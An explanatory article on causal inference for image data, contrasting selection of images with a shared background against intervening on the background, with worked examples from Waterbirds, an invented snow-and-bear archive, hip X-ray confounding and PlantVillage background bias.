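# Conditioning as a substitute for intervention: training on images that share a background

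## How does selecting images with one background differ from changing the background?

In causal inference, conditioning on a variable means keeping only the data in which it already has a certain value, while intervening on it means setting its value from outside, whatever it would otherwise have been. When working with photographs, it is easy to confuse the two. Someone who wants pictures of animals on grass can search an archive for them, or can replace the background of every picture in the archive with grass. Both collections have only grass backgrounds, but they contain different animals. The search returns mostly cows and horses, since those are the animals people photograph in pastures, while the edited archive still includes camels and penguins.

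Searching for pictures that share a background takes little effort and requires no control over how the pictures were made. Whether it can replace repainting the background depends on what the pictures are for.

### Images, factors and causal graphs

Researchers in machine learning often treat an image as the product of a few latent factors, which are properties of the scene such as the type of object, its position, the background and the light. Changing one factor usually alters many pixels, but changing the image does not alter the factors. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) illustrates this with a camera: breaking it changes the image but not the background. Under that paper's definition, one variable causes another if intervening on the first may change the second, but intervening on the second does not change the first.

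Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, write the relation as x = g(z), where z is the list of factor values, x is the image, and g is the process that renders the image from the factors. In their example, the image shows two balls in a box, and z contains the two coordinates of each ball.

Factors can influence each other as well as the image. A causal graph shows these influences as arrows from causes to effects. In the two-ball example, the position of Ball 1 limits where Ball 2 can lie, so the arrows run from Ball 1's coordinates to Ball 2's. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of this formalism. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) builds the graph from equations. Each variable in the model has a function that computes its value from its direct causes, some of which may lie outside the model, and the graph has an arrow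 for each direct cause. Observational data are data that arise while all these functions run undisturbed, such as an archive of photographs that nobody arranged for the purpose.

A neural network receives the pixels and has no direct access to the factors. A trained network's representation of an image is the vector of numbers it computes from that image. In an ordinary network, one of those numbers may depend partly on the background, the object and the light. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines causal representation learning as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. Ahuja and colleagues count a latent factor as identified when a learned coordinate provably equals the true factor up to a simple change such as shift and scale. For example, the coordinate could measure a ball's height in centimetres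 above the floor or in pixels above the bottom edge of the image.

### Seeing a value and setting it

P(· | B = b) is the distribution of everything else among the data in which the background B has the value b. Setting the background to b from outside gives another distribution, P(· | do(B = b)). Pearl's do-operator replaces the function that would normally compute B with the constant b and leaves the rest of the model alone. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into B, a correspondence that *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) examines in detail. The arrows out of B stay, because whatever depends on the background still does.

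An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* shows how much the two distributions can differ. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency 20 percent of the time. The deficiency raises both her probability of eating a banana and her probability of having a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Even so, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana, because eating one is a sign of the deficiency. If someone else made her eat a banana every day, the probability would be 0.26, her overall rate of migraines.

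The deficiency is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together. Conditioning on the banana changes the odds of the deficiency, and therefore the odds of the migraine. Intervening on the banana does not change how common the deficiency is. In the extreme case, both variables copy their common cause. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, in this case, observing one variable makes the other certain, while setting it leaves the other's probability at p, the prior probability of the common cause.

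In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) trained several standard image generators on pictures in which a hidden variable influences both a handwritten digit and the colour behind it. The generators reproduced the observational bias. The colours they produced with a given digit followed the confounded data and differed from those that an intervention on the digit would produce.

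In image classification, this problem is called spurious correlation. It is an association between the label (the class the classifier should output) and some other factor, and it may not hold where the model is used. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes confounders as a frequent source. Desks tend to appear in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* points out that putting a desk in a bedroom doesn't turn the room into a workspace or the desk into a bed. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, which may rely on grass and sand if those are easier to learn than the animal's shape.

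### Selecting, setting and assigning at random

The Waterbirds dataset makes it possible to calculate what each operation does, because its creators chose the backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from an existing collection of bird photographs that came with a pixel-level outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95 percent of the waterbirds on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land. The dataset is still in regular use, and Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, count it among three standard benchmarks.

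Roder and Schweighofer list how many training images have each combination of label and background. The totals and percentages can be calculated from their four counts.

| | Land background | Water background | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |
| Share of waterbirds | 1.6% | 85.2% | 23.2% |

The label came first, and the probability of a water background depended on it, so the causal graph has an arrow from label to background and none from background to label. The bird and the background each have an arrow into the image.

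*Selecting* the images with a water background keeps 1,241 of them and discards 3,554. The result is a fixed-background subset, meaning the images of an observational dataset that share one background value. Waterbirds make up 85.2 percent of it. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, since the share of waterbirds overall (0.232) times the share of waterbirds on water (0.950), divided by the share of all images on water (0.259), is 0.852. The dependence of background on label enters through the second of these terms, 0.950. Selection doesn't change any picture, but because a water background is evidence of a waterbird, it raises the share of waterbirds from 23.2 to 85.2 percent.

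*Setting* every background to water means pasting all 4,795 cut-out birds onto lakes and oceans. The result still has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, so the share of waterbirds stays at 23.2 percent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the joint probability of all variables is a product with one term for each variable given its direct causes, and an intervention removes only the term for the variable it sets. For Waterbirds the product is P(label) × P(background | label), so setting the background removes the second term and leaves P(label). P(waterbird | do(B = water)) is therefore 0.232, while selecting images with water backgrounds gives P(waterbird | B = water) = 0.852.

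*Assigning* backgrounds at random is also an intervention, but it imposes a distribution on the background, whereas setting imposes a single value. If a coin toss decides the scene for each cut-out bird, about 557 waterbirds and 1,841 landbirds get a water background, and roughly as many of each get a land background. Waterbirds then make up about 23.2 percent of the pictures on either background. The coin toss removes the arrow from label to background, as setting does, but it keeps both kinds of scene in the data, so a classifier can learn from the same sort of bird in front of each.

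Selecting images with one background and repainting every image's background both produce a dataset with a constant background. Repainting is an intervention because the new background carries no information about how each image was chosen, whereas the selected images were chosen for their background.

Some datasets and training methods imitate random assignment of backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues split each class equally between land and water in their validation and test sets, so selecting only the water images from the test set leaves the mix of classes unchanged. Roder and Schweighofer start with images whose backgrounds are correlated with the label. Their method trains a small network to separate foreground from background, fills the hole left by the object, and pastes each object onto a randomly drawn background during training. In its general form, the method first draws the type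 of background, with equal odds, and then a particular scene of that type. Joint balancing also aims to make label and background independent, but it does so by resampling or reweighting existing images.

### What the selection distorts and what it leaves alone

The water subset has almost six waterbirds for every landbird, while the full training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird. This large distortion of the class mix does not imply that the waterbirds in the subset look different from waterbirds in general, and in this dataset there is good reason to think they look much the same.

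The reason is again how the images were made. A bird's plumage, pose and size in the frame come from the original photograph, and the new background was added afterwards. A mallard photographed while swimming keeps its swimming posture when it is pasted into a bamboo forest. As long as the exceptional 5 percent were chosen without regard to how the birds looked, the waterbirds on water and the waterbirds on land are two samples from the same population. If S is the bird's appearance, P(S | waterbird, B = water) equals P(S | waterbird), and likewise for landbirds. The distribution of appearances in the whole subset still differs from that in the whole dataset, but only because waterbirds and landbirds make up 85.2 and 14.8 percent of the subset, compared with 23.2 and 76.8 percent of the dataset.

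Sample rows on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, are consistent with this. Black-footed albatrosses appear mostly on water but twice on land, and the groove-billed ani, a landbird, appears many times on land and once on water. The rows show that a single species can occur on both backgrounds, but there are too few of them to show that the proportions match. The match can only be rough in small groups. Sagawa and colleagues list seventeen kinds of waterbird, from albatross to Pacific loon, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land average about three per kind.

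We can't assume this of ordinary photographs. A duck's legs are usually hidden underwater on a real lake but visible on a real lawn. Selecting lake pictures from a nature archive would change both how many ducks there are and what a typical duck looks like. Waterbirds is a mild case in this sense, but the jump from 23.2 to 85.2 percent still occurs.

### The purpose of the subset

The idea that selecting images might substitute for an intervention comes from Ahuja and colleagues. Their theory needs two sets of images, one observational and one in which some latent factor has a fixed value while the remaining factors follow some distribution. The second set can come from do-interventions in a causal graph, with or without feedback loops. It can also come from selecting observational data in which the factor already has that value, so that the remaining factors follow their distribution conditional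 on it. Their example is "subsampling images in observational data with a fixed background color". This involves no intervention, but their theorem on identifying the factor covers it on the same terms as the do-interventions.

The theorem is compatible with the Waterbirds calculation because the two apply to different questions. If someone wants to *predict the effect* of changing the background on some quantity, the distribution under do(B = b) is itself the target, and an error in the class mix directly affects the prediction. For example, a classifier that outputs "waterbird" for every image is right 85.2 percent of the time on the selected water images, but it would be right 23.2 percent of the time if every bird in the training set stood in front of water.

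Someone else may want to *identify the background factor*, which means finding a coordinate of the representation that depends only on the background. A set of images in which the background stays fixed while the other factors vary helps with this. Whether waterbirds make up 85 or 23 percent of those images matters much less than whether the other factors still vary enough. The background must, however, be fixed in the relevant sense. A background colour can be a single value, but the "water" of Waterbirds includes both oceans and lakes, so selecting it fixes the type of scene while its details can still vary.

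The remaining purpose is to train a classifier that ignores the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the usual way and measured 97.3 percent accuracy on average but 60.0 percent on its worst combination of label and background. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* argues that a training set must contain examples that break the correlation in order to separate the features that matter from the spurious ones. The water subset has 184 such examples, the landbirds on water, and its background type is constant and so cannot predict the label. But the subset contains no land, so training only on it gives a classifier no practice in treating a bird the same way when the background changes from water to land.

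## When do conditioning and intervention give the same distribution?

Selecting the Waterbirds images with water backgrounds gave a different share of waterbirds than pasting water behind every bird, because the label had influenced the background. In other causal graphs, the two operations give the same distribution. Lemberger and Oblin (2020), in *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, describe an air pump that keeps up the pressure in a room. Someone who has only watched the pump can predict the pressure at each speed, and the prediction still holds when they set the speed themselves. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, uses a barometer to show the opposite case. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but forcing the needle down is not. Air pressure influences both the needle and the storm, whereas nothing in the pump example influences both the speed and the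 pressure in the room.

### Back-door paths and rule 2

A path in a causal graph is any series of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from B to Y starts with an arrow into B, so the next variable on the path is one of B's causes. In the barometer example, the back-door path is needle ← air pressure → storm.

Whether a path transmits association depends on its middle variables. In a chain, i → m → j, and in a fork, i ← m → j, the end variables vary together unless we condition on m. Among days with the same air pressure, the needle's position doesn't help predict the storm. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, as in i → m ← j. Here the end variables are unrelated until we condition on m, or on something that m influences. A path is blocked if any variable along it stops association, and open otherwise.

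A group of observed variables C satisfies the back-door criterion if B influences none of them and conditioning on them blocks every back-door path from B to Y. In that case

P(y | do(b)) = Σ_c P(y | b, c) P(c).

In this calculation, called adjustment, we compute the result within each value c, then average the results, weighting each by how common its value is in the whole population. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proposed using diagrams to check whether a researcher's assumptions are enough to determine a causal effect from non-experimental data.

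If no back-door path is open in the first place, C can be empty and the formula shrinks to P(y | do(b)) = P(y | b). To see why, let c stand for the values of B's direct causes and compare two sums:

P(y | b) = Σ_c P(y | b, c) P(c | b)

P(y | do(b)) = Σ_c P(y | b, c) P(c)

The sum for P(y | b) follows from ordinary probability theory. Lemberger and Oblin derive the sum for P(y | do(b)) by removing the term for B given its causes from the joint distribution. Both sums contain the factor P(y | b, c), because once we know the causes of B, it makes no difference to Y whether B took its value naturally or was set from outside. The sums differ only in how they weight the causes. Selecting images with background b weights the causes by their distribution among those images, while setting the background to b weights them by their distribution in the whole population.

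If B has no causes in the model, there is nothing to weight. If B has causes that are related to Y only through B, then P(y | b, c) is the same for every c, so any weights give the same average. One of these two conditions holds when no back-door path is open.

Rule 2 of the do-calculus expresses the same idea as a test on the graph. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do, and Pearl calls the second one "action/observation exchange". In its simplest form, we delete every arrow that leaves B. If B and Y are independent in the graph that remains, then P(y | do(b)) = P(y | b). The deletion removes everything that B does to Y, so any association left over must come through a back door. The full rule allows for other variables, some of them set (x) and some merely observed (w):

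P(y | do(x), do(b), w) = P(y | do(x), b, w),

provided that Y and B are independent given x and w once we have deleted the arrows into X and the arrows out of B. Readers who look the rule up should know that Lemberger and Oblin list it as rule 3. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) notes that it needs a richer kind of causal model than the other two rules, since it connects the meaning of an intervention with that of an observation.

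The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since associations along two open paths could happen to cancel. The three rules together are complete, however. According to Pearl, if no sequence of them removes the do from an expression, the graph and the observational data do not determine its value.

### Four causal graphs for a background

Suppose we want to know which objects would appear if someone set the background to b, but we only have pictures selected for having that background. Whether the objects in these pictures have the same distribution as they would if someone set the background depends on where the background came from.

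**If nothing in the model influences the background B**, there are no back-door paths from B to any outcome, so selecting images by background gives the same distribution as intervening on it. This holds for the mix of objects, the images, and anything a network computes from them. It also holds when a coin toss decides the background, because the coin influences nothing else. Lemberger and Oblin explain the success of randomised trials in this way.

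Even when the two distributions agree, the selected pictures may have a different mix of objects from the archive. If meadows attract cows, the meadow pictures contain many cows, and so would pictures taken after someone had turned every site into a meadow. Selection therefore predicts the effect of creating a meadow, but not the effect of painting grass behind an animal already photographed, because that is an intervention on the picture rather than the place.

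**Background and object have a common cause.** An invented archive holds 1,000 photographs, half from a northern region and half from a southern one. Snow appears in 80 percent of the northern photographs and 20 percent of the southern ones. Bears appear in 60 percent of the northern photographs and 10 percent of the southern ones. Within each region, snow and bears are independent.

| | Photographs with snow | Of these, with a bear | Photographs without snow | Of these, with a bear |
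|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| South | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 250 | 500 | 100 |

Selecting the snow pictures gives P(bear | snow) = 250/500 = 0.50. To find P(bear | do(snow)), we adjust for region. Bears appear in 60 percent of northern snow pictures and 10 percent of southern ones, and half of all photographs come from each region, so P(bear | do(snow)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35. Selection overstates this probability because 80 percent of the snow pictures are northern.

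The same adjustment for pictures without snow also gives 0.35, the share of bears in the whole archive, so snow has no effect on bears. In the two selected subsets, however, bears appear in 50 percent of the pictures with snow and 20 percent of those without. The back-door path snow ← region → bear accounts for the whole difference.

Within one region, conditioning and intervention give the same distribution. In the north, 240 of 400 pictures with snow show a bear, as do 60 of 100 without snow. P(bear | snow, north) and P(bear | do(snow), north) are both 0.60. Someone who needs only northern photographs can therefore select by background without correction.

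**The object or the label influences the background.** The back-door path from background to object is a single arrow, so it has no intermediate variable to condition on. But we don't need any adjustment to find the mix of objects. Pearl notes that an intervention can affect only variables downstream of the one it sets. The background doesn't influence the object, so P(object | do(b)) is P(object), the object's share of the whole dataset. Selecting images by background gives a different mix, as it did for Waterbirds.

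If the outcome is the image, the back-door path is background ← object → image, and conditioning on the object blocks it. This is why selection distorted only the class mix in Waterbirds. We can correct the mix by averaging over the classes, weighted by their shares of the full dataset.

**Background and object both influence which pictures enter the dataset.** Suppose snow and bears are independent in the world, with snow in 50 percent of the photographs people take and bears in 30 percent. An editor builds an archive from these photographs, keeping only those that show snow or a bear. Inclusion is a collider, snow → inclusion ← bear, and everyone who uses the archive has conditioned on it. Every snowless picture in the archive shows a bear, because the editor would otherwise have excluded it. Selecting the snowless pictures therefore gives P(bear) = 1, but the correct answer for the world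 is 0.30.

This graph has no back-door path from snow to bear, because the path through the collider starts with an arrow out of snow. Checking only for back-door paths would therefore miss the problem. The back-door criterion also forbids conditioning on anything that the background influences, and conditioning on inclusion violates that requirement.

What counts as the right answer here depends on when the intervention takes place:

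- If someone removed the snow from every scene before the editor looked, the editor would keep only the bears. Selection predicts this correctly, and rule 2 allows the exchange if we treat inclusion as an observed variable.
- If someone paints over the snow in the finished archive, the archive's own mix remains. It keeps 65 percent of all photographs, and 30/65, or about 46 percent, of those show a bear.
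- In the world as a whole, bears appear in 30 percent of photographs with or without snow.

Colliders can also lie in the middle of a back-door path, so adjusting for more variables is not always safer. *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives the path A ← L → L2 ← Y. It is closed until an analyst adjusts for the collider L2, and it closes again if the analyst also adjusts for L.

The image is a collider, since background and object both influence it. Selecting snow scenes by keeping pictures with mostly white pixels conditions on a consequence of the image, so the subset will also include close-ups of polar bears. The fixed-background subset has to be selected using a background label or a measurement that the object doesn't affect.

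The frequencies in an archive do not determine which graph is correct. Without the column for region, an arrow from snow to bear and an arrow from bear to snow fit the bear photographs equally well. P(bear | do(snow)) would be 0.50 under the first and 0.35 under the second. To choose between them, we need to know something about how the photographs came about.

### Images and their representations

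To evaluate a trained network, we need the distribution of the images or of the representation, not just the mix of objects. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, worked out when selection gives the same distribution as intervention. They assume that several factors produce the image and that confounders may influence the factors, but that no factor influences another. In one of their examples, a collection of 3D-printed objects, changing an object's colour doesn't change its shape, but the printer can make certain shapes only in some colours, so shape and colour vary together.

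Three parts of their Proposition 1 carry the back-door criterion over to images:

- *Part (e)*: setting one factor leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. No arrows lead from one factor to another, so do(snow) leaves bears at 35 percent, while conditioning on snow moves them to 50.
- *Part (f)*: the remaining factors are a valid adjustment set. If o stands for the values of all factors other than the background, then P(x | do(b)) = Σ_o P(x | b, o) P(o), where x is the image.
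- *Part (g)*: if there is no confounding, conditioning alone gives the interventional distribution of images, P(x | do(b)) = P(x | b).

Part (f) is useful because it doesn't require us to observe or identify the confounder. A confounder can affect the image only through the factors, so every back-door path from the background to the image passes through one of the other factors. Holding those factors fixed blocks all of these paths.

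For example, suppose snow and bears are the only factors, and one coordinate of a representation averages 0.9 on snow pictures with a bear and 0.1 on snow pictures without one. Half of the selected snow pictures show a bear, so the coordinate averages 0.50 over them. Under do(snow), 35% of pictures show a bear, so it averages 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38. To calculate the average under do(snow), we need to know which pictures contain bears, but not which region they come from.

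Adjustment requires labels for every other factor that matters. The assumption that factors don't influence each other excludes the two balls in a box, where the position of one ball limits the position of the other. If the background influences the object, adjusting for the object would remove part of the effect that we want to measure.

Suter and colleagues built a test for encoders on this proposition. An encoder is a network that computes a representation from an image. Suppose that one coordinate should track the animal and ignore the background. Their interventional robustness score measures how well it does so, in four steps:

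1. Set the animal to some value, such as bear, and compute the coordinate's average.
2. Set the animal to the same value and the background to a particular value as well, and compute the average again. The distance between the two averages is the disagreement caused by that background.
3. Take the largest disagreement over all backgrounds, then average these worst cases over the animals, weighted by how common each animal is.
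4. Divide by the largest shift from the coordinate's overall average when all the factors may change, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 means that changing the background never moves the coordinate when the animal is held fixed, and 0 means no robustness. The interventions in steps 1 and 2 matter if other factors vary with the background. If photographers stand further back in snow, animals look smaller in the selected snow pictures. A coordinate that responds only to size would then appear to respond to snow. Adjusting for distance, as in part (f), avoids this mistake.

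To estimate the score from observational data, the algorithm groups the images by animal and background and takes a weighted average in each group. An image gets less weight if its animal and background are common among images with the same remaining factors. When all factors are independent, these weights are equal, so the plain average over a selected subset is enough. The running time grows linearly with the number of images.

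Suter and colleagues applied the score to five variational autoencoders, each of which compresses an image into ten numbers, called coordinates, and reconstructs the image from them. The factors were shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The scores ranged from 0.33 for the standard model to 0.72 for a variant called β-TCVAE. β-TCVAE came last on an older measure based on how useful each coordinate is for predicting each factor.

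One coordinate of another variant was in the top 18 percent on that older measure and in the top third on a measure based on mutual information, but in the bottom 4 percent for robustness. On average it followed the scale of the shape almost linearly, but a change of position or orientation could still move it considerably. This is good evidence that the score finds weaknesses that the other measures miss. It does little to test the correction for confounding, because benchmarks of this kind, such as dSprites, contain every combination of factors exactly once, so conditioning and intervention give the same distribution.

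Several other tests of representations also depend on conditioning and intervention giving the same distribution. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) use the term "intervention-based metrics" for methods that build subsets of images with one factor in common and compare their representations. These methods select images rather than set the factor. The name fits on a benchmark with independent factors, but Almudévar and Ortega point out that factors are rarely independent in real data, where a banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow and a strawberry-shaped one hardly ever is. A subset of yellow fruit therefore consists mostly of bananas and lemons.

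### Missing combinations and vague values

Adjustment requires overlap, also called positivity. Every background we compare must have positive probability at every value of the variables we adjust for. Otherwise the formula includes a term, P(y | b, c), that we have no data to estimate.

Suppose that none of the southern photographs in the bear example had snow. We would still know that 60 percent of northern snow pictures show a bear, but we would not know the share for southern snow pictures, which makes up half of the average. That share could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(bear | do(snow)) could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. More northern photographs would not narrow this range.

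*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of gap. A random gap is a combination that is possible but happens to be missing from the data, so collecting more data can fill it. A deterministic gap is a combination that cannot occur, such as a hysterectomy in a biological male. Snow in the south would usually be a random gap, while a shape that the printer can't make in a certain colour is a deterministic one. An image editor can sometimes fill even a deterministic gap, by recolouring a picture of an object to show a combination the printer can't make.

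Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Suter and colleagues report that their estimate usually works well when the groups of factors they fix contain one, two or three factors each, and that larger groups require compromises. One compromise is to divide each factor into fewer, coarser values, which puts more images into each combination but makes the score less sensitive.

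Coarse values also make it hard to satisfy what Bulbulia calls causal consistency, the assumption in causal inference that the outcome we observe under a treatment is the outcome the treatment would produce if someone assigned it. The difficulty arises when one name covers several different treatments. For example, "water" covers both oceans and lakes, so do(B = water) has no definite meaning until we specify which, or in what proportions.

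Suppose a classifier is right on 90 percent of lake pictures and 70 percent of ocean pictures, and 80 percent of the water pictures in an archive show lakes while the rest show oceans. If an editor selects the water pictures, the classifier's accuracy on them is 86 percent. If the editor instead pastes lakes and oceans behind the animals in equal numbers, its accuracy is 80 percent. The two figures differ even if nothing confounds water with the animals, because selecting and pasting produce different proportions of lakes and oceans.

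A coarse background label can also conceal confounding. If gulls appear mostly at sea and ducks mostly on lakes, the kind of water depends on the bird, even when the share of pictures labeled "water" is the same for both. Splitting "water" into "lake" and "ocean" exposes the confounding and makes the intervention better defined, but it leaves fewer images for each combination of bird and background. With a limited archive, a more precise intervention therefore comes with less overlap.

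### Questions about a single picture

Adjustment is used for questions about a population of pictures, but a person may want to ask about a single output. For example, if a photograph has no snow and the classifier did not output "bear", they may want to know whether it would have done so if there had been snow. This question combines an observation and an intervention in the same case.

*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) studies formulas of this kind. A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a table for each variable of its probabilities given every combination of its direct causes. The tables alone generally give only a range for the answer. They contain the probability of "bear" with and without snow, but not how often the same picture would be labeled "bear" in both cases.

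Galhotra and Halpern obtain a single answer by assuming that outcomes are independent, both between the tables of different variables and between different rows of the same table. They prove that under this assumption, the probability of any formula with interventions follows from probabilities without interventions, and so from observational data. The relevant combinations of causes must have positive probability, which is the overlap requirement again. For complicated formulas, the number of probabilities to estimate can be enormous.

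One of their examples shows how much depends on the assumption. A variable X influences a variable Y, and both can be 0 or 1. X is 0 half of the time. Setting X to 0 makes Y equal to 0 half of the time, and we can assume that setting X to 1 always makes Y equal to 1. With independence, the probability that both are 0 and that Y would have been 1 if X had been 1 is 1/4. In another model with the same probabilities for X and for the effects of setting it, the answer is 1/2, because a hidden confounder links the variables so that setting X to 0 would make Y equal to 0 in exactly the cases where X is already 0. In that model, Y is always 0 when we observe X = 0, although setting X to 0 makes Y equal to 0 only half of the time.

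In the bear archive, 20 percent of snowless pictures contain a bear. Suppose that without snow, the classifier does not output "bear" on 20 percent of pictures with a bear and 95 percent of pictures without one. Out of 100 snowless pictures, it then does not output "bear" on 4 with a bear and 76 without, so 5 percent of these 80 contain a bear. Suppose also that with snow, it outputs "bear" on 95 percent of pictures with a bear and 20 percent of pictures without one. For the photograph without snow, Galhotra and Halpern's formula then gives 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20, or about 0.24, as the probability that snow would have changed the output to "bear".

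This figure depends on the assumption that, once we know whether a picture contains a bear, the classifier's mistakes on it with and without snow are independent. That is doubtful for images, because the classifier may well miss a bear half hidden behind a tree on both backgrounds. Galhotra and Halpern accept that their assumption can fail when an unobserved variable affects the outcome in several rows of the table, but consider it appropriate when all the direct causes are observable. For a photograph, those causes would have to include the bear's position, how much of it is visible, and the light. The archive would also need enough pictures of each combination, with and without snow.

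## What if background and object share a cause?

In the invented archive of snow and bears, region influenced both the background and the animals, and every photograph had a region label. Real image collections have similar variables, such as the hospital that took an X-ray or the day someone photographed a leaf. Two studies, from 2019 and 2022, measured how much a model can gain from these variables.

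### X-rays from a dozen machines

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in a New York hospital system. About 3 percent of the X-rays showed a fracture. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into a list of features, and simple classifiers used those features to predict 20 variables. These were the fracture itself, five variables describing the patient, including age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 describing the hospital's procedures, including the scanner model and whether the order had priority.

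The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the target property above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture and 1.00 for scanner model. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, probably because hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different departments, which have different machines. The patient's condition then influences both the probability of a fracture and the look of the X-ray.

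Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the classifier recognised fractures or only the circumstances associated with them by changing the test set while keeping the model fixed. They kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and paired them with fracture-free X-rays that were increasingly similar in other respects.

| How the team chose the fracture-free X-rays | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
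| Matched on age and gender | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure, 0.52, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is compatible with guessing. Part of the drop does not reflect a flaw in the model, since age and falls affect the risk of a fracture, and matching removes whatever the model had gained from them. But the drop from 0.67 to 0.52 came from matching on hospital variables, most of which have little to do with the bone.

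The result doesn't hold for every fracture model. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised each one in ten numbers, eight of which depended more on the scanner than on any other variable. A fine fracture line could easily get lost. When they ran the same test on a model that William Gale and colleagues had trained in Australia, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. That model had twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures, and it first zoomed in on the hip joint at much higher resolution.

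Keeping only the X-rays from one machine would be the medical equivalent of a fixed-background subset, but it wouldn't have removed the problem here. In the whole collection, 15 of the 19 patient and hospital variables correlated with fracture, and each of the other four correlated with it on at least one machine. Some of those four correlations may be due to chance, since there were about a dozen machines to check, but most of the 15 variables have nothing to do with which machine took the picture.

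### Leaves on plain backgrounds

PlantVillage, a popular collection of 54,305 leaf photographs, looks like an ideal case of a constant background. Its makers laid single leaves on a grey or black surface and photographed them outdoors with one camera. Each of the 38 classes pairs a crop with a disease or with "healthy". Many models trained on it have exceeded 98 percent accuracy.

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides. These pixels show the background surface, not the disease. Using only these pixels, a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, correctly classified 49.0 percent of the test photographs, whereas guessing at random among the 38 classes would be right 2.6 percent of the time. The same procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits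 with uniform backgrounds, gave 11.7 percent accuracy, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing.

Noyan attributes the result to how the photos were taken, including the light and the photographer's habits. The photographers worked on both sunny and cloudy days. If they finished one disease on a sunny morning and began the next when it was cloudy, the session would be a confounder, because it would determine both which disease was photographed and the shade of the grey background.

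Sunlight falls on the leaf as well as the surface, so cutting out the leaf doesn't remove this confounder. An earlier team had removed the backgrounds and lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy, yet its model's accuracy fell from 99 to 31 percent on photographs from other sources. Noyan also tried to predict the class from a single number, the blur of the photograph. Accuracy was 11.7 percent for whole photographs, 10.0 percent for leaves alone and 10.8 percent for backgrounds alone.

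The blur test is weaker than it looks because the classes differ greatly in size. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, count 3,209 photographs of one tomato disease in a smaller version of PlantVillage. A model that always answered with that disease would be right on at least 6 percent of the full collection, so 2.6 percent is too low a baseline. The eight-pixel result is far above both figures.

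Using 20,638 photographs in 15 classes, Molhi and colleagues trained a network on equal parts of original photographs, leaves on black, and leaves on random noise. It scored 98.97 percent on original photographs, 96.62 percent on leaves alone and 23.58 percent on backgrounds alone. They compare the last figure with 6.7 percent for random guessing, but the largest class makes up 15.5 percent of the photographs. They also note that their cut-outs were imperfect and may have left the leaf's outline in the "background" images. Because they tested only the final network in this way, the experiment doesn't show how much the mixed training helped. The high score on leaves alone also doesn't prove that the network recognises disease, since the lighting of the photo session still affects how the leaf looks.

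### What a constant background leaves in place

Selecting images by background fixes only the background. The camera, site, lighting and other features can still vary with the class. In the bear archive, 240 of the 250 snow pictures with a bear come from the north, compared with 160 of the 250 without one. A classifier that labeled every northern snow picture "bear" and every other snow picture "no bear" would be right 66 percent of the time without using the animal at all. If northern pictures have different trees or a different camera, a network trained only on the snow pictures can learn that rule.

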